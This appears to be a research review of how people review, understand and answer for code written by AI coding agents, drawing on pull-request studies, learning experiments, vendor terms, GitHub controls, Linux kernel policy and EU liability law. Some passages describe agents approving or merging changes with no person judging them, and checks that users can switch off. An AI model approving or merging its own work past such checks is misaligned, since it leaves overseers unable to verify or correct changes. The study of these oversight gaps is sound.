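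"Reviewed" has a very broad meaning in these results. Every pattern in Raida and Hou's classification includes at least one reviewer, even though Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for most of the pull requests in largely the same data. This is probably because Raida and Hou also counted people who had only merged or closed a pull request as reviewers. Some of the commits attributed to humans may also be the agent's, since Codex usually commits under the developer's name. Raida and Hou's study is good evidence that a single person usually handles an agent's pull request, but not that this person examines the code.

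In an interview for Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida said that in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months, most of those pull requests still had a single reviewer. The merge rate was almost the same whether one person was involved (81.2%) or several (80.3%). A second reviewer may still help, because getting a fault corrected before the merge improves the code without changing the merge rate. The two groups also had different mixes of work, since the single-person pull requests were more often new features and the others were more often fixes.

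### Agents reviewing agents

Agents now do much of the recorded review. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, agents were the only reviewers on 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 53% of the reviewed human ones, so automated review is not mainly a response to agent authorship. The difference was larger for pull requests reviewed only by people, which made up 25% of the reviewed human pull requests and 8% of the reviewed agent ones.

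About a quarter (26%) of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after seeing only an error message. The remaining comments also range from detailed technical feedback to short messages such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and Duma and colleagues put both in the same category.

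When people do discuss agent-written code, the discussion can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Review could be both less frequent and longer if people skip the easy changes and concentrate on the difficult ones. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

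Companies report more human review than the open-source data show. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, November 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. The two answers are compatible because a team can use both kinds of review.

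CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in presenting human review as overstretched. The 82% figure doesn't obviously help sell its product, but it is self-reported, and some of the same respondents described fairly shallow checks. 58% said that when they review AI-generated code, they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

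An AI reviewer can examine every change, which no human team could do at high volume. But it may not be independent of the agent that wrote the code. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread the task when writing and again when reviewing. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, might catch more, but none of these studies measured how many faults agents find in each other's work.

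### How much a person can read

Most projects in the 2025 data had enough reviewers for agents' work. The median repository in Raida and Hou's sample had one or two agent pull requests in three months. The load was concentrated in a few small teams. Repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests, although the typical one had as few as the typical large project. But by November 2026, 45% of LeadDev survey respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown.

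Agents can write code much faster than people can carefully review it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the Zig programming language to Rust. He moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In their study of review and defects, McIntosh and colleagues treated 200 lines an hour as the fastest acceptable reading rate, because earlier research had linked faster reviewing to lower-quality software. At that rate, reading 535,000 lines once would take 2,675 hours.

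To read the code in eleven days, one person working around the clock would have had to cover about 2,000 lines an hour, ten times the recommended maximum. A team working eight hours a day would have needed about 30 reviewers reading 200 lines an hour each, or 15 reading 400.

These numbers are rough estimates. They use the length of the Zig original, and the Rust version may be longer or shorter. A reader who knows the old code could also go through a close translation faster than through new code. The 200-line limit is also imprecise, since McIntosh and colleagues got much the same results with a limit of 100. But one engineer could not have read the whole port in 11 days at any plausible rate.

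Agent-written changes may also be slower to read than human ones of the same length. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 developers on reviewing agents' multi-file changes. Reviewers often had no explanation of why the agent had chosen one solution over another. The agent also presented risky and routine parts of a change with equal confidence, so reviewers couldn't easily tell which parts needed the closest review. The developers helped design a tool that would mark the riskier files and lines. In a follow-up survey, 63% of 43 respondents expected it to reduce their effort, but they had only watched an animation of it.

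Tests can replace some of this reading. Gerrit, the review tool that Qt uses, separates testing from review. A verifier, which may be a program, runs tests to check that a change does what it should and doesn't break anything that used to work, while a reviewer criticises the change itself. Tests work unusually well for a port because the old program's output shows what the new one should produce. The team can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference, which finds most of the ordinary mistakes without anyone reading half a million lines.

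Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. They can easily miss a security weakness that depends on unusual input, and they are little help in judging whether the code is needlessly complicated or safe to change. They are also less useful for new features, which have no old version to compare with. If an agent misunderstands which postcodes a shop should accept and then writes both the check and its tests, the tests will pass even though the shop rejects valid addresses. Someone who read only the tests might catch that mistake in a few minutes, but changes to tests were the kind of agent work that people most often merged without review.

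## How reviewers learn and forget code they did not write

Suppose a developer carefully reads and approves a postcode check written by an agent. Three months later, orders start to fail, and the engineer on call asks the developer how the check works. The developer may not be able to give a useful answer, for either of two reasons.

The developer may never have understood the postcode check. No person had to work out the rules for valid postcodes to write the function, and ten minutes of reading may not have been enough to learn them. Alternatively, the developer may have understood the check in the week of the merge but forgotten it since, or may remember a version that an agent has since rewritten.

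Forgetting code and never learning it need different remedies. Notes or an occasional second look can bring back knowledge that has faded, but a team can't refresh what nobody learned. Most obviously, agents keep people from learning code in the first place. They may also add to the loss of existing knowledge, because people's memory of a module goes out of date sooner if the module changes faster.

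### What reviewing teaches

Teams have long expected review to spread knowledge as well as catch defects. In *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (2013), Rigby and Bird measured this by counting the files each developer had changed, then adding the files each had reviewed. Including reviewed files raised the total by 66% to 150%, depending on the project.

Review exposes people to a lot of code they would otherwise never see. Counting the files they reviewed doesn't measure how much they learned, because a file counted the same whether the reviewer studied it for an hour or approved it at a glance.

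*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what Microsoft's developers and managers wanted from review with what they got. Most wanted it to find defects. It found fewer than they expected, but it also spread knowledge and kept teams aware of each other's work. Reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes, an obstacle to these benefits that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) highlights from the study.

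In both studies, people had written the code and usually understood it, so a good review gave the team a second person who knew the change. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it. If only the developer who ran the agent looks at the change, as seems to have happened with most of the agent-assisted merges in Gao and colleagues' data, the knowledge stays with that one person.

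Commit history doesn't show who has read which code, so researchers have looked for other signs of knowledge. In *A Degree-of-Knowledge Model to Capture Source Code Familiarity* (2010), Fritz and colleagues combined authorship with logs of which parts of the code each developer had opened and edited in their programming environment. Using data from two professional teams, they found that both helped explain how well developers knew the code.

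An interaction log could be used to credit someone like Dana, who wrote one change to her module but reviewed twenty. But agents make such logs harder to interpret. If the log includes files the agent opened and edited, it will show a lot of activity that taught the developer nothing. If it leaves out conversations with the agent, it will miss a developer who spent an afternoon asking about a module without opening a file.

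### How knowledge fades

Psychologists often describe forgetting with a curve that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the nineteenth century. A simple version is

$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

Here *R* is the share of the original knowledge that remains after *t* days, and *S* is the strength of the memory, measured in days. If *S* is 60 days, 61% remains after 30 days and 22% after 90.

Suppose that writing a module gives the author a knowledge level of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that reviewing it gives the reviewer 0.4. These levels, like the 60 days, are invented. After 30 days, the author is at 0.55 and the reviewer at 0.24. The author takes about seven weeks to fall to 0.4, where the reviewer started.

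A reviewer who keeps returning to a module can end up knowing it better than an author who does not. Dana's twenty reviews in six months average one every nine days. If each review restored her knowledge to 0.4, it would never fall much below 0.34, while an author who had not looked at the module for 90 days would be down to 0.20. This estimate ignores that each review covers only part of the module, which would lower her score, and that repeated reviews would probably take her above 0.4.

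The formula also doesn't account for changes to the code. If an agent rewrote half of the module during the first 30 days, the author's 0.55 would apply only to the other half, and their knowledge of the current module would be about 0.27. However good their memory, the author would have to read the rewritten half to know it.

In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger and colleagues tested whether a curve like this fits programmers by surveying 60 open-source developers about their familiarity with files and comparing the answers with the projects' version histories. According to the summary in *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022), developers were less confident about a file's contents the longer they had been away from it, and more familiar with files they had worked on repeatedly. Ünal and colleagues also point out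 that a survey captures only what developers believe they remember.

The 2022 paper therefore describes an experiment in which forty students would work on the same Java project, doing a first task and a final task about a week apart. Half of them would do two more tasks in between. The paper is a registered report, a plan that researchers submit before they collect their data, so its only results come from a pilot with four people. The two who did the extra tasks finished the last one in 73 and 99 minutes, compared with 175 and 229 minutes for the other two. They had also been faster on the first task, and by the end they had had more practice as well as a shorter break, so the pilot can't isolate the effect of forgetting.

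*Breaks and Code Quality* (Amoroso d'Aragona, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) is also a registered plan without results. It proposed to look for forgetting in project histories by testing whether developers' code gets worse after a long break from a project. A developer who makes a mistake after returning may have forgotten nothing and may simply not know what colleagues changed in the meantime, a problem that agents make more pressing. To allow for this, the study would measure how much of the code other people had modified during the break. It would also count reviews and comments as activity, not only commits, which a study of reviewers' memory would need to do.

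Neither paper reports main results, so the case for a forgetting curve in programming rests largely on the 2018 survey and on older studies of project histories, which don't control for many other influences. It is very plausible that developers forget code, but much less certain how fast they forget it or whether reviewers forget faster than authors.

### How much people learn when AI writes the code

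There is better evidence on how much people learn in the first place. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it uses the same test for code people wrote, code they produced with AI and code they had never seen. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method unaided and produced another with an AI chat. For a third method, they read only the task description. The researchers then planted faults in all three pieces of code and asked participants to find them.

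Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in unseen code. They took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds per fault, respectively, after statistical adjustment. Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in code they had written and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code.

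So the AI-assisted code was much closer to self-written code than to a stranger's. Using the chat cut the average programming time by about ten minutes, while the later search for faults took only half a minute longer. But each task was a single method, which a person can reread in a minute or two, and the search came in the same session as the programming. Three participants who noticed little difference expected it to grow with the size of the task. A team lead also can't rely on developers to report the gap, since 18 of the 33 who rated their understanding gave both pieces of code the same rating.

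The chat users in that experiment still had to copy, test and often correct the code. A coding agent does more of this work for the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

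The students then answered twelve questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Next, everyone had to add features with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent group did little better than the other group, even though most of them started from more complete code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the agent group did worse.

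This study also comes closest to testing whether reading code can replace writing it, because the agent's users could review its edits before accepting them. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically by sending their next prompt. The seven still averaged less than the students who had written their own code. Seven people are too few to settle the question, and they had also scored higher on an earlier web programming test, so reviewing may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

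*More Code, Less Understanding?*, a third experiment, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, measured code ownership in an unusual sense, as a person's ability to answer questions about code they have just written. Its 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, each did one task with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. After each task, a language model generated technical questions about that participant's code. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

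That is a loss of one answer in eight, but the median participant with AI completed more than twice as much of the task as the median participant without it. Participants with AI may have known a smaller share of a larger program. Whether this leaves a team better off depends on which part of the code nobody can explain. It probably doesn't matter if that part is a routine export function, but it could if the code decides which customers can place an order.

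*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 developers did two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. A quiz straight afterwards tested the library's concepts, not the participants' knowledge of their own programs. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (an effect of 0.74 standard deviations) and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The paper calls the gap in scores 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

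The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned by running into errors and having to fix them. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment similarly said that their own earlier mistakes had taught them where to look for faults. If that is right, review has a built-in weakness as a way of learning, because the reviewer usually sees the working version and none of the failed attempts before it.

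#### Whether the gap widens with time

Only one of these experiments retested its participants later. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed 55 first-year students who solved three problems in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% compared with 69%) but recalled less about the work, both immediately afterwards (41% compared with 53%) and after 48 hours (39% compared with 52%). The amount lost did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the ChatGPT students had learned less rather than forgotten faster.

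Both groups forgot very little in two days, perhaps because of the study's design. They took the same quiz twice and knew that a follow-up was coming. Being tested on something helps people remember it, so the first quiz may have helped them retain knowledge that they would have forgotten in ordinary work. The quiz also mixed questions about details of the solutions with general programming questions, and people don't forget general knowledge in two days.

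Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI help had no significant effect on how much Python beginners retained, either immediately or a week later. Given both results, whether AI help affects retention is still an open question, even for students.

None of these studies tracked what reviewers know about agent-written code over months, which is the period that matters for the engineer on call. The experiments tested people who wrote code with AI help, rather than reviewers, mostly on small programs and within an hour or two. They used models from 2024 and 2025, which made mistakes that the participants had to deal with. Developers who use current agents may have fewer mistakes to learn from.

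A company could run the missing study fairly cheaply by asking reviewers a few questions about a merged agent-written change after a day, a month and three months, with different reviewers each time so that earlier quizzes don't refresh anyone's memory. Asking the same questions about human-written changes would show whether the gap starts at the merge or later.

### Feeling responsible for code one does not know

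Besides knowing the code, authors tended to feel that it was theirs, which may be why many of them kept an eye on it. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students with ChatGPT considered 45% of the answers they submitted their own, compared with 81% for students with web search.

Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026), in *Whose Code Is It?*, separated the feeling of owning code into parts. Their participants programmed with an AI assistant that offered minimal help, made substantial suggestions or generated the complete code. Participants' sense of possessing the code fell with each increase in the AI's autonomy. Their sense of identifying with it held up until the AI wrote everything, then dropped sharply. They already felt less responsible for the code when the AI made substantial suggestions.

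Yet participants were as willing at the highest level as at the lowest to accept accountability for the code in a production system and to be open about how they had made it. This is only partly reassuring, because they were saying what they would accept in an experiment, where they would not have to deal with a failure. A developer who accepts accountability for code that no longer feels like their own is also in an uncomfortable position.

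In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 students on a software course in Brazil. The students worked in pairs, using agents, and had one week to build an application with a target of 100,000 lines. On average, they credited themselves with half of the ideas and a fifth of the code. Most said they could not explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent, but about half still felt responsible for its defects.

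Students' sense of ownership was not related to how much of the work the repository attributed to the agent, but it was higher among those who had read more of the generated code. If reading causes the feeling, review could restore some of the ownership people lose when agents write the code. It could equally be that students who cared about the project read more of it. The assignment was also an extreme case, since no pair could have read 100,000 lines in a week.

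Working developers describe a milder version of the same thing. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. In a possibly overlapping group, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

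The true share who approve such code could be higher than half, because the question tied the behaviour to one reason. Someone who relies on passing tests to approve code they don't understand might have disagreed with the statement. The sample also isn't representative, since the researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, then discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions to remove careless and fake answers.

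Reviewers had trouble understanding their colleagues' changes long before coding agents existed, which also makes the admission less alarming. Still, 59% of the respondents said that understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding, a higher share than for any other part of supervising agents.

Some developers avoid the problem by writing code themselves. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues surveyed 448 Microsoft developers for *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) and found that those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to want AI to do it. And 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This protects developers' knowledge only of the code they choose to write themselves.

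### Asking the agent to explain

A serious objection to this concern about memory is that a team no longer needs to keep knowledge of the code in people's heads, because it can produce that knowledge whenever it needs it. When orders fail, the engineer can ask an agent to explain the postcode check and get an answer within minutes. The agent is still available when colleagues resign or go on holiday, and it reads the current code instead of relying on someone's memory of it. Developers already work this way to some extent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 54% used agents to explore unfamiliar code or technologies.

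The experiment with 151 professional developers gives this some support. Developers who had never seen the AI-assisted code extended it about as fast as other code, without AI help. Even in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants found two-thirds of the faults in unseen code on their own, and an explanation from an agent might well have helped them find many of the rest.

None of the experiments here tested that directly, but several compared people who asked AI for explanations with people who asked it for finished work. In most of these comparisons, those who asked for explanations did better. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who relied heavily on the AI to write or debug the code averaged below 40%. Four participants who only had the AI write code averaged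 39%, while two who did the same but then asked questions about the result averaged 86%.

These groups had two to seven members each, and the participants had sorted themselves into them. Someone who asks follow-up questions despite being told to finish as fast as possible is probably a keen learner anyway.

Research outside programming supports the same conclusion. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had AI while studying scored higher on a later test without it. The gain was about a quarter of what a study session added on its own, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group. Excluding students who admitted to breaking the rules reduced the effect to 0.15 standard deviations.

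*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 211 participants, and attributes it to Contractor and Reyes. The gains were concentrated among participants who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The paper also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help harmed later performance without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In these trials, too, participants chose how to use the AI.

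Balepur and colleagues' result doesn't fit the pattern. The six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as the 65% for those who pasted in the task criteria. Perhaps they asked because they were already confused, or they may have read the explanation as passively as others read the code. With six people, the result could also be due to chance.

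All of these comparisons are about whether people retain knowledge from an explanation. The objection only requires that an engineer with an agent can deal with a failure about as well as one who already knows the code. A fair test would give both engineers the same incident and the same agent, and measure how long each takes and how often the repair is right.

An engineer who knows the code would probably keep some advantage, because an agent can only guess at reasons nobody wrote down. Its guesses may sound as confident as the rest of its explanation. Somebody has to notice when a guess is wrong, and debugging was the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind.

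An agent is also a poor substitute when the question is about a person's conduct. An agent that can explain the function to a manager or a customer still can't explain why a developer thought it was safe to merge in March, unless the review comments record the reason. Otherwise only that developer would know, and they may not remember by June.

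## Who is answerable under contracts, platform records and law

A developer who can't explain the postcode check may still have to answer for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) used the term "forum" for whoever can demand that answer and attach consequences to it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of coding agents' documentation and terms of service, starts from Bovens's definition of accountability.

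After a failed checkout, a manager can question the developer, a customer can complain to the shop, and a court or regulator can demand answers from the company that made the software. An agent can generate an explanation of its code, but no manager, customer, court or regulator can usefully impose consequences on it. Cancelling the subscription penalizes the company that sells the agent. A person or firm therefore has to answer for agent-written code, and contracts, platform records and laws don't always identify the same one.

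### Missing control and misplaced blame

People usually hold an operator responsible for a machine because the operator controls it and can foresee what it will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines weaken this justification. It seems unfair to blame an operator who can't predict the machine's behaviour, but the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

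The gap should be narrower for coding agents than for a self-driving car, because people can inspect code before it has any effect. A developer can't predict exactly what an agent will write, but can read the postcode check and refuse to merge it. If they merge it unread, that is their own choice, which they can be asked to justify. Nobody can read all of a change as large as the Bun port, but somebody still decides to rely on the tests.

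The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it. Suppose a manager expects a developer to approve 40 agent-written pull requests a day, and one breaks the checkout. The project history shows the developer's approval but not the manager's target.

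A team can try to close a responsibility gap by naming one person for each change, so that there is always somebody to question. But this can create a crumple zone, where that person is unfairly held responsible for a change they had no time to read or no authority to reject.

### What the terms of service assign

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers generally gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users ownership of the output but require them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers use the service at their own risk, and the company's liability is capped at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

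The terms for Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also include indemnity clauses, which require users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers its business customers some protection of this kind, but not if they disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features.

Treude argues that this division of responsibility made sense when a person supervised each suggestion closely, but fits less well as agents carry out longer tasks. The terms treat an agent's work like any other use of the tool, no matter how much of it the agent did unsupervised. Anthropic's terms do cover actions such as operating other software, but the user bears the risk of these too.

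Not every customer has an explicit duty to check output. In August 2026, Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms for individual users required them to review, test and validate output before using it. Three documents for enterprise customers, who probably run agents on the largest scale, had no such requirement. The general law may still require enterprise customers to check, as may the Microsoft terms to which one of the documents refers, which Farrag and Saber did not collect. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms both require customers to evaluate output.

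None of the 18 policy documents collected ties responsibility to a particular step in software development. Where a word such as "assignment" appears, it means transferring a contract or licence, not giving an agent a task. A developer could therefore read the terms closely and still not know whether the person who assigns the task, the reviewer or whoever merges the code is responsible for checking it.

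### One change, event by event

Farrag and Saber compared the terms with the documentation for the tools and the platform. Their collection of 121 items includes the policy documents, product documentation for four agents (GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and GitHub's pages on its controls. They divided the path from task to deployment into nine events. For each event, they asked who may act, who is recorded as having acted, who must check the work, who bears the consequences and what record survives.

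Their results for Copilot's cloud agent are roughly as follows. A dash means the question doesn't apply at that event. The terms make the user responsible throughout, so the table leaves out the consequences.

| Event | Who may act | Whom the record names | Required check | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the task | Users with write access | The person | — | Issue assignment |
| Plan the work | The agent | — | None, but the user can read the plan | Plan visible in the session |
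| Write the change | — | Agent as author, person as co-author | — | Signed commit with a link to the session log |
| Open the pull request | The agent | The agent | — | Pull request |
| Run automated checks | — | — | A person must allow the run, unless the team turns this off | — |
| Review | — | — | None, only advice to review | Comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approve | Neither the agent nor the person who assigned the task | A different person | Another person's approval, if the project requires one | Review submission |
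| Merge | People only | — | The agent can't merge its own pull request | Merge event |
| Deploy | Named reviewers | — | Approval, if the team sets this up | Deployment approval |

Suppose the shop's team lead assigns the postcode fix to Copilot. The commit lists Copilot as the author and the lead as co-author. Someone with write access has to click a button before the automated checks run. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the button works even if that person hasn't read it.

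GitHub then prevents the lead from approving the pull request, because the lead asked for it. Farrag and Saber consider this the clearest accountability rule in their collection. It treats the person who assigned the task much like an author, who shouldn't be the only one to check their own work. But the pull request needs a second person's approval only if the project's settings require it. Otherwise the lead can look at the change and merge it without submitting a review, which leaves no record that anyone looked.

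GitHub also documents an "agent merge" feature. When a user instructs it to, an agent session fixes whatever is blocking a pull request and merges it as soon as the project's rules allow. The limits on Copilot's cloud agent therefore don't guarantee that a person performs every merge.

Devin's documentation recommends human review before a merge but doesn't require it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model blocks merges that no person has approved, until somebody retries the merge manually. Auto mode is the default in interactive sessions on some plans, but not in unattended runs or for enterprise customers. Across all the tools and GitHub's own controls, Farrag and Saber counted 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check takes place. Users can turn off, leave off or potentially bypass 13 of them.

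#### What the record can prove

If the new check starts rejecting valid postcodes, an investigator can establish who assigned the task and which commit introduced the fault, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone checked the code properly. Farrag and Saber found no documented record, at any event or for any of the four tools, that the user had carried out the check the terms require. The records show that someone approved or merged the change, but not what they read or understood.

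GitHub's audit log, which organisations use to trace activity, doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that contains only a comment, and it keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record can't show who endorsed the change. This seems too strong, because the pull request's own page normally shows who approved it, even after the log entries expire. The page still can't show whether the approver read the code.

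Their broader finding also needs some caution because it depends on something being absent from a large set of documents. They made eight specific claims that some feature was undocumented, and later checks refuted five. Repeated readings of the relevant pages support the claim about missing records of checking, but it is also a claim that something is absent.

Farrag and Saber studied documents rather than what teams do. A team may keep careful review notes that no vendor's documentation mentions, or may ignore every rule it has configured. The study includes no incident or lawsuit in which a missing record mattered. It may also be unrealistic to expect a record of careful reading. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the argument that reading code leaves no natural trace and that a compulsory checkbox would show compliance rather than judgement.

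#### Approval by an agent

The mismatch is greatest for a Cursor product called PR Routing & Approval. A team sets the approval criteria and the highest level of risk the agent may accept. The agent estimates the risk of each pull request and can approve those at or below that level, unless an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person's attention. Cursor states in its documentation that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

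Under Cursor's terms, the user is responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it. Farrag and Saber don't think this contradicts the product, because on an ordinary reading of a contract, someone who delegates a task remains responsible for it. But the user's contribution may be a threshold they chose months earlier. If the agent rates the postcode check as low-risk and approves it, the project has an approval for a change that no person has judged.

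Teams have long let bots approve or merge routine package updates under fixed rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests. These bots don't assess the content of the change, and anyone can read the rule to find out why a merge happened. Cursor's agent, by contrast, judges each change.

The audit log has a field that marks actions by AI agents, so an investigator might be able to tell that no person gave the approval. But a team can run Cursor's agent through a shared service account, and none of the pages Farrag and Saber collected confirms that GitHub would mark that account as an agent. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code reviewer approve changes too, though the option is off by default.

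### Sign-off in open-source projects

Many open-source contributors have no employer or contract in common, so projects need another way to establish who answers for a change. Linux contributors add a Signed-off-by line to the commit message to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Maintainers who pass the change on add their own lines, creating a chain of named people.

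The Linux kernel's current policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off line because only people can legally certify the statement it represents. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. If an AI assistant finds a bug, it must leave a person to send the report.

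The policy grew out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a person had to be accountable for every patch (a proposed change) and that contributors should disclose their use of AI. Under the written policy, which arrived with Linux 7.0, contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model.

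The Linux kernel policy still covers responsibility but no longer includes the disclosure line. In July 2026, Jeff Layton proposed deleting the line because many contributors left it out, it gave AI companies free advertising and nobody had a clear use for the information. According to the message that circulated a milder proposal by Christian Brauner (2026), at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches. The policy adopted Brauner's version for a time, shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM".

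This did not last either. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in the run-up to Linux 7.3 included the line, although developers were thought to use AI far more widely. In October, Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the original policy, proposed dropping the requirement. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to restrictions on particular tools and argued that developers should understand their work whatever tools they use. Linuxiac noted on 16 October that the project had not yet merged the change, but Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) described it as certain to proceed. The current policy no longer mentions the line.

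Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out in a reply to Layton that a separate Linux kernel document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still asks contributors to disclose AI use. It covers contributions in which a tool wrote a meaningful part, such as a new function from a chatbot. Maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). The reviewer would then see it, but it would normally not be in the commit history that a later investigator searches.

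A sign-off comes closer than a GitHub approval to recording the required check, because the policy makes the submitter responsible for reviewing AI-generated code. But it doesn't prove that the review happened, since Git can add the line automatically and the certificate itself covers the right to submit the code, not its quality. Contributors may also find it hard to verify that right for agent-written code, because they usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's work.

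### Copyright in agent-written code

Someone can be responsible for code without having enforceable rights in it. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The US Copyright Office lets people claim their own contributions to a work that also contains AI-generated material, which can include how they selected and arranged that material. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone generally did not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, given the technology then available.

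A developer who rewrites parts of an agent's code has a better copyright claim than one who merges the first draft. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service assign users the provider's rights in the output, "if any", but a provider can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. A firm could be fully responsible for a component and still be unable to use copyright to stop a competitor from copying it. It may have other protection, such as trade secrecy, if it keeps the code private.

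LPAR argues that dropping the disclosure line will make the kernel's open-source licence, the GPL, unenforceable in the United States, because nobody will be able to separate human from AI-generated code. This is very unlikely for the kernel as a whole, because a company that copied it would also copy decades of code that people wrote before coding agents existed. The argument is more plausible for a dispute about a single recent file, where the contributor might have to show what they wrote themselves.

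### Product liability and security duties in the EU

Two recent EU laws make companies answerable for software whether a person or an agent wrote it. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must bring it into national law by that date.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by showing that its engineers reviewed an agent's work with reasonable care. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. The directive avoids much of Matthias's problem because liability doesn't depend on finding somebody who controlled or foresaw the agent's behaviour.

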